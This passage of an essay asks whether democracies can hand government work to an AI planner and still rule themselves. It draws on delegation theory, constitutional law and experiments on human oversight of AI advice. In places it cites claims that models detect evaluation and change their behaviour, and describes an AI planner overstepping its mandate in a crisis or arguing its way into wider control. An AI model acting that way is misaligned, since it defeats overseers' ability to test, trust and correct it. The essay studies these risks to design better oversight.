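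Revising matters because people often discover what they want by seeing what it would involve. Suppose parliament tells the AI planner to shorten the housing queue, and the planner finds that the fastest way is to build hundreds of studio flats for single people. The queue would shrink, but large families would wait longer than they do now. Some members would then realise that they had wanted to help children growing up in one room, not to shorten the queue as such. If the planner went ahead without consulting them, it would follow their instruction without doing what they wanted, and they would have no chance to notice beforehand that the instruction was wrong.

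Parliament couldn't debate thousands of judgments a year, but many of them would raise the same questions. Suppose the planner faced 5,000 such judgments a year, and most of them raised one of forty questions, such as how much a child's health should count against a pensioner's or whether to build on farmland. Parliament could manage forty debates a year. The planner could draft the options, estimate who would gain and lose under each, and then apply Parliament's answers to individual cases.

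This only works if somebody notices which choices are about ends. If the planner decides which questions are worth parliament's time, it controls the agenda, and the example of the three blocs shows how much the agenda can affect the outcome. Even without any intent to deceive, the planner might classify the choice of studio flats as a technical matter of construction speed. Members of parliament and citizens would need to be able to call in a choice that the planner had treated as routine.

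### A delegate for every citizen

Perhaps citizens wouldn't need parliament to do this for them if each had their own AI system. In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI agent trained to reflect their opinions, ethical intuitions and views on how to share out resources. The agents would read each proposed law and vote on it. Citizens could decide how much freedom to give their agents, and could step in to vote directly.

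The proposal addresses Rousseau's complaint about size, because ten million people who can't assemble in a square could still vote, through their agents, on all 5,000 of the planner's judgments. Each citizen would have equal influence, with no professional politician as an intermediary. Lazar and Manuali, who are sceptical overall, grant that such agents might represent people more faithfully than politicians do.

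Lavi acknowledges that people who give opinions without bearing responsibility for the consequences may become capricious, and that someone could manipulate the agents through the news they read. She thinks the most pressing problem is that the leaders who set up the system would have to give up their own power. She calls her proposal almost "paradoxical" for this reason, but argues that it is worth trying even though it is unlikely to succeed.

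Accuracy is another problem. Lazar and Manuali describe researchers who trained language models on survey data from Brazil's 2022 election to predict what individuals would think about policies. Lazar and Manuali judged in 2025 that no such system could reliably track a person's political judgments. Models have improved a great deal since then, so it is safer to assume that a perfect predictor will exist and ask whether it would be enough to make the AI's plans people's own decisions.

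Even if the three blocs had perfect delegates, the cycle would remain. Hospitals would still beat homes, homes would beat the grid, and the grid would beat hospitals. The delegates might negotiate a way out, but then each would be trading away things its owner cared about, on terms the owner had never seen.

Lazar and Manuali's main objection is that delegates treat people's preferences as fixed. Updating the preferences regularly would help, but it can't give people the experience of having their minds changed by meeting someone who disagrees with them. Tasioulas similarly argues in *The classical key to the AI revolution* (Engelsberg Ideas) that democracy should combine citizens' considered judgments about the common good, which they form by debating one another as equals. He thinks a list of preferences can't replace those judgments.

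Suppose a bus driver in Bloc B has told her delegate that she wants homes. At a public meeting she hears a man describe how his wife waited for a cancer drug that never came, and she goes home in favour of hospitals. If the delegates had made meetings unnecessary, she would not have heard him. A good enough delegate might predict that his story would have changed her mind, and vote for hospitals on her behalf. Even if the prediction was correct, the driver would still believe in homes, and she couldn't tell a neighbour why she had voted for hospitals. Like the colonial governor who built the railway that the inhabitants would have chosen, the delegate would have made the decision for her, even though it was the one she would have made.

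A defender of delegates can fairly reply that most citizens don't go to public meetings, and that many vote for the same party all their lives and never read a bill. A delegate that followed their instructions might give them more influence than they have now, and it wouldn't replace any reasoning on votes they would otherwise have ignored. But parliament does much of a modern democracy's reasoning in public, where citizens can hear it and argue about it. If delegates replaced parliament, that public debate would disappear too, unless enough owners kept stepping in to have it themselves.

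The same software could instead tell the bus driver which three of this month's votes would affect her most, make the best case for the side she is inclined to reject, and leave the vote to her. Lazar and Manuali support using language models this way, to help citizens find information and understand each other but not to make the formal decision. Tasioulas also thinks AI could help far more people take part in politics, for example by moderating discussions among those most affected by a decision.

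### When a mandate transfers only the work

Citizens could give an AI planner an enormous amount of work and still make its plans their own decisions. To do so, they would have to write the AI's mandate as equals, and at least five other conditions seem necessary.

- The mandate has to settle some real disagreements. If every bloc can vote for it without giving anything up, it probably leaves the disagreements to the planner.
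- When the planner comes to a question about ends that the mandate leaves open, the question has to go back to the people or their representatives. In an emergency the planner could act first, but its answer should lapse unless they adopt it.
- People have to choose the rule for breaking ties, ideally before they know whom it will favour. They could choose a lottery, or tell the planner to prefer whichever plan does most for the poorest tenth. The rule would then be one of their decisions.
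- Citizens have to be able to follow the planner's reasons and question them. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, argues that if you choose an agent who already shares your aims, you can rely less on punishing it and more on talking. Each side asks and answers questions, and both check whether they still agree. An aligned AI planner is an extreme case of such an agent, so this kind of conversation would matter more as alignment improved.
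- Citizens have to go on forming views of their own, and be able to change the mandate when those views change. This rules out an AI that decides for good, because the people of 2040 cannot supply the will of the people of 2070.

A country might meet these conditions in some areas and not in others. For example, its housing policy could count as its people's own decision, while its energy policy benefits them without being their decision.

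The farmer could lose her field either way. In one version, parliament spent a month debating whether to build upwards in the cities or outwards onto farmland, and chose farmland over the objections of the party she supports. The AI planner then compared sixty fields near railway stations and picked hers because it drains best. In the other version, parliament asked only for well-being, and the planner chose to build on farmland because it concluded that people care less about farmland than about the view from their windows. The field, the price and the 400 homes are the same in both versions, but only in the first was there a debate that her side can return to and try to win next time.

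## On what terms do democracies already delegate, and do those terms fit AI?

In the version where parliament chose farmland, neither the farmer nor most of her fellow citizens made that choice. They had elected members of parliament, who debated the question and left decisions about the sixty fields to someone else. Modern democracies make nearly all their decisions by delegating like this, and some of their agents, such as central banks, know far more than the voters and take no orders from them. If a country can delegate to central bankers and remain a democracy, perhaps it can delegate to an AI planner on similar terms.

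### The chain from voters to officials

The political scientist Kaare Strøm treats parliamentary democracy as a chain of delegation. In a comparison of 17 West European countries, Strøm, Müller and Bergman (2003) divided the chain into four stages: voters delegate to members of parliament, parliament to a prime minister and cabinet, the cabinet to its individual ministers, and ministers to civil servants. Accountability runs in the opposite direction. A clerk who loses a family's housing application answers to the minister, the minister to the prime minister and parliament, and members of parliament to the voters at the next election.

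Any link can fail in two main ways. The principal may pick the wrong agent, because candidates know more about their own abilities and aims than the people choosing them do. Economists call this adverse selection. For example, a future housing minister might keep quiet during the campaign about wanting to build on farmland. The agent may also do the job badly once appointed, because the principal can't see what it is doing. This is called moral hazard. For example, a minister might approve sites without reading the flood reports.

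*Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies* (Strøm, 2000) argues that parliamentary systems may be particularly good at choosing whom to delegate to but are less reliable at keeping those people honest afterwards. A minister has usually spent years in a party and in parliament, where colleagues could see how she behaved. Once in office, she does work that parliament often learns little about. Strøm also warned that the mechanisms for screening politicians were weakening.

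An AI planner has no such career, so people would have to choose it largely on test results. The tests could cover far more situations than a minister meets in a lifetime. But Tony Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. Human candidates also behave differently when they are being judged, but a politician has to keep this up for years in front of rivals who want her job.

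### Inspections and complaints

Principals can control an agent by screening candidates and limiting the mandate before they delegate, and by inspecting its work and keeping the power to reverse it afterwards. Thatcher and Stone Sweet (2002), in *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, define the agent's "zone of discretion" as the powers it receives minus the controls its principals keep. If two AI planners can each choose sites for 40,000 homes, but parliament can annul only one planner's choices, that planner has the smaller zone of discretion.

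Controls make delegation less useful. If a minister has to approve every site, she might as well do the planning herself. Principals therefore try to give the agent just enough freedom to be useful, and accept some difference between what they wanted and what they get. They may also delegate for less respectable reasons, and Thatcher and Stone Sweet include avoiding blame for unpopular policies among the usual reasons. An AI planner would suit this purpose well, since a minister could blame the software for closing a hospital.

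*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz 1984), the best-known account of how legislators watch their agents, distinguishes police patrols from fire alarms. On a police patrol, Congress inspects a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. With fire alarms, it gives citizens and interest groups the means to find out what the agency is doing and to object, and it steps in when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress had sensibly chosen fire alarms, which take less of its time and effort, and that critics were wrong to think it was neglecting oversight.

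Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) gives the less flattering explanation that routine monitoring takes time and wins few votes, while a scandal makes headlines. Both explanations may be partly right, though congressional committees also do a great deal of oversight that no complaint prompted.

Fire alarms would work for some of an AI planner's mistakes. The farmer knows that she has lost her field and has every reason to complain. But suppose the planner's forecasts slightly undervalue home insulation, so it never considers a programme that would have spared 3,000 children from asthma. None of the parents could tell that the planner had affected them. Much of what a planner does is leave things out, and people rarely complain about a programme they have never heard of.

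Parliament would need patrols to find such mistakes. Suppose 50 of the planner's 5,000 judgments a year are seriously wrong, and parliament has time to examine 100 chosen at random. On average it would examine one of the seriously wrong judgments a year, and in more than a third of years it would examine none. It could do better by concentrating on the most important judgments, if it could identify them without relying on the planner.

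### Agents that democracies leave alone on purpose

Sometimes principals could control an agent but choose not to. Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, thinks lack of expertise can't fully explain this, because politicians write very detailed tax laws and can hire experts when they need them. He thinks the main reason today is credibility. A government holds power only until the next election and can't bind its successor, so people have good reason to doubt its long-term promises.

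For example, a company that builds a power line can't move it afterwards, so politicians can then win votes by forcing prices below what the company needs to recover its costs. If the company expects this, it won't build the line, and everyone is worse off. Letting an independent regulator set prices makes the promise of fair treatment believable. Majone cites economic historians who think this is why nearly thirty American states took utility regulation away from their cities between 1907 and 1922.

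The same argument supports independent central banks. A government that promises low inflation may be tempted to cut interest rates before an election, but a central banker who does not need votes is less tempted.

Majone calls such agents trustees. An ordinary agent carries out its principal's wishes and can expect to be corrected if it strays. A trustee receives broad authority, more or less permanently, and often governs those who appointed it. Thatcher and Stone Sweet give the example of the EU's Court of Justice. The court is a trustee when it interprets the EU treaties, because its rulings bind the member states that signed those treaties. When it interprets an ordinary EU regulation, it is closer to an agent, because legislators who dislike the ruling can change the regulation.

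The term comes from private law, where a settlor puts property into a trust, a trustee manages it, and beneficiaries receive the proceeds. Rasmusen (1997), in *A Theory of Trustees, and Other Thoughts*, applies it to judges and central bankers. A trustee must serve the beneficiaries, but they can't simply tell it what to do. Majone, in *Nonmajoritarian Institutions and the Limits of Democratic Governance*, argues that this duty should be the central principle for unelected bodies. He would address the democratic problem by making these bodies more accountable without reducing their independence.

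Under many handover proposals, people would appoint a trustee. In Plan A, the AI that controls the nuclear missiles is useful because politicians can't order it to help with a coup. That fits Majone's argument quite well, since nearly everyone opposes coups, expects to keep opposing them, and knows that a future leader might be tempted to attempt one.

The case for trustees fits an AI planner with a mandate to "raise well-being fairly" much less well than it fits a central bank. Trustees help a people keep a promise that it might be tempted to break. But if citizens come to think that children's health should count for more than it did ten years ago, they have changed their minds, perhaps for good reasons, rather than given in to temptation. A trustee that held them to their old view would prevent them from governing themselves. A central bank avoids most of this problem because its goal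 is narrow and changes little.

### When delegating pays

Economists have a simple model for deciding whether to delegate. The principal knows what it wants but not the facts, while the agent knows the facts but wants something slightly different. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) traces this line of work to Bengt Holmström's 1984 paper.

Suppose a country has to decide how many homes to build next year. The right number is the one its people would choose if they knew everything about births, migration and building costs. They know only that it is equally likely to be 30,000 or 50,000. If they decide alone, their best choice is 40,000, which misses by 10,000 either way. The model squares the miss because large mistakes usually do disproportionate harm. Measured in thousands of homes, the miss is 10, so the loss is 10² = 100. In general, the loss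 from deciding alone is s², the variance of the right number.

The AI planner knows the right number of homes but aims *b* away from it. Perhaps it gives more weight than voters do to people who have not moved to the country yet, so it always builds 6,000 homes too many. It builds 36,000 when people would have wanted 30,000, and 56,000 when they would have wanted 50,000. Counting homes in thousands, the loss is b² = 6² = 36 in both cases.

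People should therefore delegate when b² is less than s², as it is here (36 is less than 100). The planner could be wrong by almost 10,000 homes every year and still do better than they would.

This changes if people don't know the planner's bias. Suppose they think it averages 6, with a standard deviation of 12. The expected loss from delegating is the square of the average plus the variance, or 36 + 144 = 180. That is more than the expected loss of 100 from deciding for themselves, so they shouldn't delegate. Even if the average bias were zero, the expected loss would be 144, which is still too high. With an average of 6, the standard deviation would have to be below 8 to justify delegation. Better tests could therefore justify delegating to the same planner by reducing people's uncertainty about its bias.

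People who should not give the planner full discretion may still gain by letting it choose within limits. Laussel and Long (2019), in *Tying the Politicians' Hands*, study how much freedom a constitution should give a politician whose preferences voters can't fully observe. They show that it should set a floor and a cap and let the politician choose in between. The range should be wider when the facts are more uncertain and narrower when the politician's preferences are more uncertain. One of their examples is a 2009 amendment to the German constitution that capped the federal government's structural deficit at 0.35 percent of GDP, with an exception for emergencies.

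Laussel and Long assume that the facts are more uncertain than the politician's preferences, but limits can also help when the preferences are more uncertain. Suppose the planner is equally likely to have a bias of +18 or −6, which gives the average of 6 and standard deviation of 12 used above. Parliament allows it to build between 30,000 and 44,000 homes, and it picks the permitted number closest to its own target. The table counts homes in thousands.

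| Right number | Planner's bias | Homes built without limits | Loss | Homes built within limits | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | +18 | 48 | 324 | 44 | 196 |
| 50 | +18 | 68 | 324 | 44 | 36 |
| 30 | −6 | 24 | 36 | 30 | 0 |
| 50 | −6 | 44 | 36 | 44 | 36 |
| Average | | | 180 | | 67 |

The limits reduce the expected loss from 180 to 67, which is lower than the loss of 100 if people decided alone. Such rules of thumb have exceptions. Anesi and Seidmann show that when only a limited number of situations can arise, it may be a mistake to give more freedom to an agent whose aims are closer to yours.

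People could also ask the planner how many homes to build and then decide for themselves. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) found that delegating is better than asking for advice as long as the conflict of aims is not too large compared with the uncertainty of the person delegating. An adviser who wants more homes has a reason to exaggerate, so the listener discounts the advice and loses useful detail. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the person delegating worse off unless the conflict is extreme, which seems to count against letting people veto an AI planner's decisions.

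But an AI planner might be honest about the facts even if its aims differed slightly from ours. It would then tell parliament that the right number was 50,000, parliament would build 50,000, and the loss would be zero. If parliament delegated the decision to the same planner, the loss would be 36. When the planner is an honest adviser, delegating only saves people time, which is a strong reason to delegate thousands of small decisions but a weak reason to delegate the forty or so large questions that parliament could debate each year.

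### What the model leaves out

In the model, value depends only on outcomes, not on self-rule. A colonial governor who builds exactly the railway the inhabitants would have chosen has a *b* of zero, so by this standard he is a perfect agent.

One could add a term, *v*, to the model for the loss of control over a decision. People would then delegate only if b² + v were less than s². In the example with a known bias of 6, they should keep the decision if *v* is more than 64. But that threshold is in squared thousands of homes, and few people have a view on how much self-rule is worth in those units. The added term also treats control as something each person can trade for housing, whereas citizens have collective self-rule together or not at all.

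The model also assumes that the people have a single target, but the three blocs have different targets because their ideas of fairness differ. And it assumes that *s* stays the same. After twenty years of delegation, the officials who used to forecast housing demand may have retired without training successors. If people's own guesses are then wrong by 20,000 homes instead of 10,000, the planner's bias could grow to 19,000 and delegating would still be the better choice, so the planner would be harder to give up even though it had not improved.

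### What legislatures may not give away

Courts in some countries limit how much a legislature can delegate, whatever the expected benefits. The American Constitution gives Congress the power to make federal laws. Since a 1928 case about tariffs, the Supreme Court has required Congress to give agencies an "intelligible principle" to guide their decisions.

The test is fairly easy to pass. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court considered a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Telecommunications companies must pay into it, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decides how much. The challengers argued that this was a tax and that Congress should at least have set a maximum rate. The Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three. It held that Congress had said whom the fund should help and what kinds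 of service it should pay for, and that this was enough to guide the FCC and limit what it could collect.

The case also concerned a private company that helps run the fund and estimates how much money it needs. The Court accepted this because the FCC had the final say. But under the FCC's rules, the estimates take effect if the FCC does nothing for fourteen days. The Court therefore accepted an arrangement much like the one in which an AI decides and people can veto. A company's AI planner might be lawful in the same position, at least for a task this narrow.

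A mandate to "raise well-being fairly" across housing, energy, health and the budget looks more like the law the Court struck down in 1935 than the one it upheld in 1944. The first let the president approve codes of "fair competition" for industries throughout the economy. The second, a wartime law, required an official to set "fair and equitable" prices, but it also listed its purposes and required him to take account of prices in October 1941. The Court has tended to want more guidance when the power is broader. It has not struck down a federal law on this ground since 1935, though, so nobody can be sure how it would rule.

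Two other American doctrines would restrict the planner. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, notes that Congress has to be extremely explicit when it delegates a "major question", one of great importance. He also cites a 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' readings of the laws that empower them. If judges treated an AI planner like an agency, they would not automatically defer to its reading of "fairly".

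In German law, it matters more who makes the decision. Under the constitution, all state authority comes from the people, and the Federal Constitutional Court takes this to require an unbroken chain of legitimation from the people to whoever exercises that authority. The chain runs partly through appointments: voters elect parliament, parliament elects the chancellor, and further appointments lead down to the individual official. It also runs through instructions, because officials have to follow parliament's laws and their minister's orders, and the minister answers to parliament. The court asks whether the two together provide enough legitimacy, so strength in one can partly make up for weakness in the other.

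An AI planner holds no office in the ordinary sense, so most of its legitimacy would have to come from its instructions. That might be enough for software that applies a detailed law under a minister's orders, but instructions as broad as a general mandate would be a weak source of legitimacy. German administrative law already makes a similar distinction. Since 2017 it has allowed fully automated decisions in individual cases only where a legal provision permits them and the decision involves no discretion or judgment. Choosing the farmer's field out of sixty would involve both discretion and judgment.

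German law does make exceptions. In 1993 the Constitutional Court accepted an independent European central bank, although independence weakens the chain of democratic legitimacy. It did so because the constitution had been amended to allow it and there was good evidence that independence helps keep money stable. Supporters of an AI planner could ask for a similar amendment, but they would have to justify it for housing, energy, health and the budget, where the goals are much harder to agree on than stable prices.

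### Could administrative law control an AI planner?

Caputo thinks administrative law, the law that governs agencies, offers a good model for delegating to AI, though he is writing about using AI to help govern AI. Agencies know more than the legislators and judges who oversee them and may pursue aims of their own. An AI planner raises the same difficulty. Courts have found ways to supervise agencies without becoming experts in air pollution or car safety.

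Courts oversee agencies largely by checking how they make decisions. An agency that makes a new rule has to announce it, invite comments, consider the evidence and give the reasons it actually acted on, not a justification it thought of later. A judge who can't tell whether a limit on a pollutant is too strict can still see that the agency ignored half of the evidence. Caputo would similarly require AI systems to give reasons and respond to public comments.

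Caputo does not want to delegate everything. AI companies, for instance, have to decide how capable a system must be before they test it comprehensively for dangers. He suggests that an AI could do the research and propose a threshold, which an accountable human might still accept or reject. He also suggests that the rules for some matters, such as autonomous AI in the military, might need human designers or at least a lot of human instruction.

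Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, is much less hopeful. He compares a future superintelligence with limited public authority to existing unelected bodies, including central banks and the European Commission. Even assuming that the AI at least tries to fulfil its mandate, he finds that the usual controls fail because they all rely on "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those who are governed.

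Caputo's lessons depend on how closely an AI planner resembles an agency, and it differs in at least three important ways.

### Scope

Agencies usually have one job each. When the health ministry and the finance ministry disagree about a drug, each has staff who look for errors in the other's figures, and parliament and journalists can learn a lot from the dispute. A single planner would settle such disagreements internally. Its many copies would also tend to share the same flaws, whereas a ministry of 10,000 people probably includes a few who would refuse a bad order or tell a newspaper about it.

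A wide mandate also requires much better alignment than a narrow one, according to Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. They argue that you should be willing to delegate every possible decision to an agent only if, after learning exactly what it believed and valued, you would come to share its preferences between any two actions. If you would still disagree about some pair of actions, you might one day face that choice, and delegating it would be a mistake.

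Limited delegation is far less demanding than delegating everything. Herrmann and colleagues give an example about betting on rain that also works for floods. Suppose a forecasting system is very underconfident, putting the chance of a flood at 60 percent when one is certain and at 40 percent when there will be none. A council that has no idea whether a flood is coming should let the system decide when to put up barriers, because its forecast is always on the right side of 50 percent. The council would not want the system to decide everything, because 60 percent might be too low to trigger a badly needed evacuation.

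The framework also allows for an AI that faces different decisions from those people would have faced. A housing ministry can negotiate with perhaps a dozen landowners at a time. An AI planner could negotiate with all of them at once, and would have to decide how much pressure to put on each. Nobody wrote rules for this when the ministry had the job, because the ministry couldn't have negotiated with every landowner at once.

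Rost describes three ways limits on an AI's scope could erode even if it never tried to seize power. Legislatures might see how well it does one job and lawfully give it another. It might exceed its mandate in a crisis, succeed, and receive approval afterwards. And the boundaries between policy areas are vague, so an AI in charge of energy could make a good case for controlling housing too. He thinks constitutional limits and an independent body to rule on boundaries might help. The American and German courts already do similar work.

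### Speed

Many existing controls rely on the agent being slow. For example, national parliaments in the EU have eight weeks to object that a draft EU law deals with something better left to member states. If enough object, the European Commission has to review the draft. In 2012 twelve parliaments objected to a proposal on the right to take collective action, and the Commission withdrew it, though it said the reason was a lack of support among governments.

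At 5,000 judgments a year, an AI planner would make about 770 in eight weeks, and many would build on one another. By the time parliament objected to one site for new homes, the planner might have moved a school, changed two bus routes and ordered a larger power cable to serve those homes. Parliament could still reject the site, but it would also have to undo those changes.

This is easier to fix than the problem of scope, because a fast planner can wait. Homes take years to build, so eight more weeks would add little delay, and the mandate could forbid the planner to act on a site until the time for objections had passed. But balancing the electricity grid can't wait even eight seconds. For tasks like that, people would have to set the limits beforehand and examine the results later.

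### Reasoning that overseers can't follow

Central banks show how overseers can cope with experts. According to Rost, a central bank is accountable in three ways: it publishes information, it explains itself to the legislature, and politicians can replace its leaders. These work largely independently. If the bank's minutes are unclear, legislators can question the governor, and if her answers are poor, they can wait for her term to end and choose a replacement.

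Rost argues that all three parts would fail together under a superintelligence, because each requires overseers who can judge the AI's work for themselves. Legislators who can't follow the planner's reasons can't tell a good explanation from a bad one, so they don't know when to replace the planner.

Rost distinguishes reasoning that is beyond human minds from reasoning that is merely kept secret. Some American judges use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. Its developer treats the method as a trade secret, but anyone with statistical training could understand it if it were published. Publishing everything would not help people understand a system whose reasoning is beyond human minds. In his other paper, Rost compares six present-day arrangements for governing AI, using ratings he made himself, and finds that disclosure helps less as the AI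 becomes more capable. He acknowledges that the arrangements for the most capable systems may simply be badly designed.

Rost's argument about superintelligence is partly true by definition. He calls the gap in ability "radical" when overseers can no longer judge the agent independently, so oversight that depends on such judgment must fail there. It is more useful to ask which tasks would create a gap that large. People can often check work that they couldn't have done. A parliament that could never design a housing programme can still count the families in the queue and compare the figure with a neighbouring country's. A thirty-year energy plan would be much harder to judge, because the results arrive late and nobody can see what another plan would have achieved. Rost suggests limiting AI authority to areas where people can judge the results.

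Caputo thinks that people might eventually understand AI systems better than they understand officials, because researchers can study a model's internal workings and monitor the reasoning it writes down. This argument has some force even today. Suppose the farmer suspects that the planner took her field to spare one that belongs to a party donor. If a minister had made the choice, a court could question the minister and read her emails, but it couldn't rerun her decision to see what she would have done if the other field's owner had not been a donor. Engineers could rerun the planner with only that fact changed, as many times as necessary. A court would then have better evidence about the planner's true reasons than it has about any minister's, provided that the planner did not recognise the rerun as a test.

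## Which kinds of oversight leave people in charge?

How much control oversight gives people depends on who judges the AI planner's decisions and what they judge. A court could learn why the planner took the farmer's field by having the decision rerun, but it would still not know whether the country ought to build on farmland or whether the new homes had shortened the housing queue.

### What to judge

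People can judge the planner's goals, plans, individual decisions or results. Judging each one would reveal different mistakes in the country of ten million.

| What people judge | A mistake they would catch | A mistake they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | The planner values a year of a child's health at twice a pensioner's, and nobody voted for that | It pursues a popular goal badly |
| Plans | 9,000 of the 40,000 homes would stand on land that floods | The builders go bankrupt halfway through |
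| Single decisions | The farmer's field lies outside the area where the mandate allows building | The same wrong policy lies behind every decision, so none of them stands out |
| Results | After five years the housing queue is longer | A plan that nobody tried would have worked much better |

Judging the planner's goals does the most for self-rule. An official could check every grant for insulating a flat and find each one correct, while the country followed a rule about age that its people had never chosen. The large questions about goals are also few enough for parliament to debate. But people who settled the goals and then stopped checking would not know whether the planner was following them.

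People can check many results without understanding the planner, but they can't always say what those results mean. If childhood asthma falls and cancer deaths rise, whether the plan has succeeded depends on how they interpret "fairly".

### Who should judge

The company that built the planner knows the most about how it works. Its engineers might discover that the planner classifies every building from before 1950 as damp because of a fault in its training data. They are less likely to announce that their product has values most citizens would reject.

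A government department could catch a plan that overspends or conflicts with a treaty, but it would be slower to object if the planner put the best new schools in districts the governing party needed to win. An independent audit office would have less reason to overlook this and could compare the districts.

Independent review already works well for some AI. In the United States, a company must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell AI software for reading medical scans. By early 2025, the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI. It publishes summaries of its decisions, collects reports of harm and can order a recall. Rost rates the FDA's accountability as strong, though he notes that it had not yet authorised any device based on generative AI. Later tests can also confirm whether a scan showed a tumour. An audit office has no such test for what "fairly"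 means, and if it settled the question for everybody, it would be ruling them.

The public would notice things that none of these bodies could. A neighbour may know that a field floods every March, even if the map doesn't show it. Tenants can report being offered studio flats when they needed family homes. Above all, only citizens can decide that they no longer want a goal. Few of them could inspect the planner's software, so they would need auditors to do it for them.

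### Asking an official to approve

Governments usually choose the simpler option of having an official approve what the software recommends. Spatola (2026) observes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping "a human in the loop" is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American policy on AI in government.

Requiring human oversight was already popular before ChatGPT. Green (2021, revised 2022) reviewed 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms. Some restricted decisions that software made alone. Others stressed that officials could depart from the software's advice, or demanded that human involvement be "meaningful".

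Green found two flaws in policies that require officials to oversee government algorithms. People mostly can't provide this oversight, because they are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. The policies also make people feel safe, which helps agencies adopt algorithms they should have rejected. When something goes wrong, the agency and the seller can blame the official who approved the algorithm's decision.

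He proposes "institutional oversight" as an alternative. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that any human checks would work. The public would then review this justification democratically, and the agency could go ahead only if the public approved. For the AI planner, this would mean testing whether officials can spot bad housing plans before giving them that job.

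### Experiments on following AI advice

Newer experiments mostly support Green's doubts. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven short puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. A third of the participants worked alone. The rest could consult a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer to some puzzles and a confident wrong answer to others.

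People who worked alone got 46 percent of the puzzles right. Those with the assistant got 71 percent right when it was accurate, but less than 32 percent when it wasn't. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they rejected its answer only 20 percent of the time. Having the assistant also made people more confident, although it was wrong about half the time.

Another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, with 450 people, tested a remedy. Some participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42 percent of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20 percent for the others. This improvement would be hard to copy in government, because officials who approve a thirty-year energy plan may retire before anyone knows whether they were right.

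Reviewers can also fail even when they know what is wrong with the software. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, asked 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking to choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. One group got advice from an AI system that ignored gender and nationality. Another group's system used both and strongly favoured men, and the researchers warned this group that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

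The two groups were equally likely to follow the advice, and did so in 55 percent of cases, according to a summary of the study by Gaudeul and colleagues. With two applicants to choose from, that is not far above chance, so the participants were not very obedient. The problem was that they were no more suspicious of the biased system than of the fair one.

*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's EU Policy Lab, reports interviews in which participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. An official in the housing ministry might similarly approve a plan she thought unfair because her minister wanted the homes built. The Lab concluded that oversight should depend on a whole system, including technical checks, training and clear guidelines, rather than on one person's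 judgment.

Simply encouraging officials to disagree with AI more often wouldn't help much. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment published in November, people overrode AI advice in 30.5 percent of trials, and the advice was correct in about two thirds of those cases. Changing how the AI presented its advice affected how often people followed it, but not how well they told good advice from bad. They accepted 77 percent of correct advice and rejected 35 percent of incorrect advice with one presentation, compared with 68 percent and 44 percent with another.

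Some studies of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine and discount evidence against it, are more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. All four used experts doing tasks that fitted their own work. A few of the nine did the same, and the bias they found was much weaker. Many of the other studies used paid online workers who had no stake in the task and good reason to hurry.

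Easy tasks also help people stay in charge. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with the general public on an identification task. When the task was easy and the AI's advice was wrong, about 8 percent of the cadets followed it, compared with 18 percent of the public.

Officials at work sometimes ignore software. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of caseworkers discussing whether to intervene in families. The caseworkers paid attention only to extreme scores. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, gave staff at employment agencies predictions of how long each job seeker would be out of work, hoping they would spend more effort on people at risk of long-term unemployment. The staff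 took the predictions seriously and changed what they did, but not in the intended way.

An experienced surveyor checking a familiar kind of building site would therefore probably do much better than Shaw and Nave's puzzle-solvers. But most of the planner's important work would be difficult and unfamiliar, and even experts take shortcuts when they supervise a capable system. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes experienced programmers who assume that an AI agent will follow its plan and that its code is correct if it passes the tests.

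Oversight also depends on how much effort it takes to correct the AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's errors when doing so took extra work. If rejecting one site for new homes meant redrawing a bus network, many officials would approve the site.

A better procedure might withhold the planner's answer from reviewers until they have formed their own. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two leading answers helped them when the model was right but did not significantly help when it was wrong. This difference did not appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers. The ministry could ask a hydrologist whether a field floods before telling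 her that the planner wants to build on it.

### How many decisions would people have to check?

Suppose the AI planner makes 200,000 routine decisions a year, such as which family gets which flat, in addition to its 5,000 larger judgments. Suppose also that one in 1,000 of these routine decisions is bad. Reviewers can't tell in advance which ones are bad, so they check some at random.

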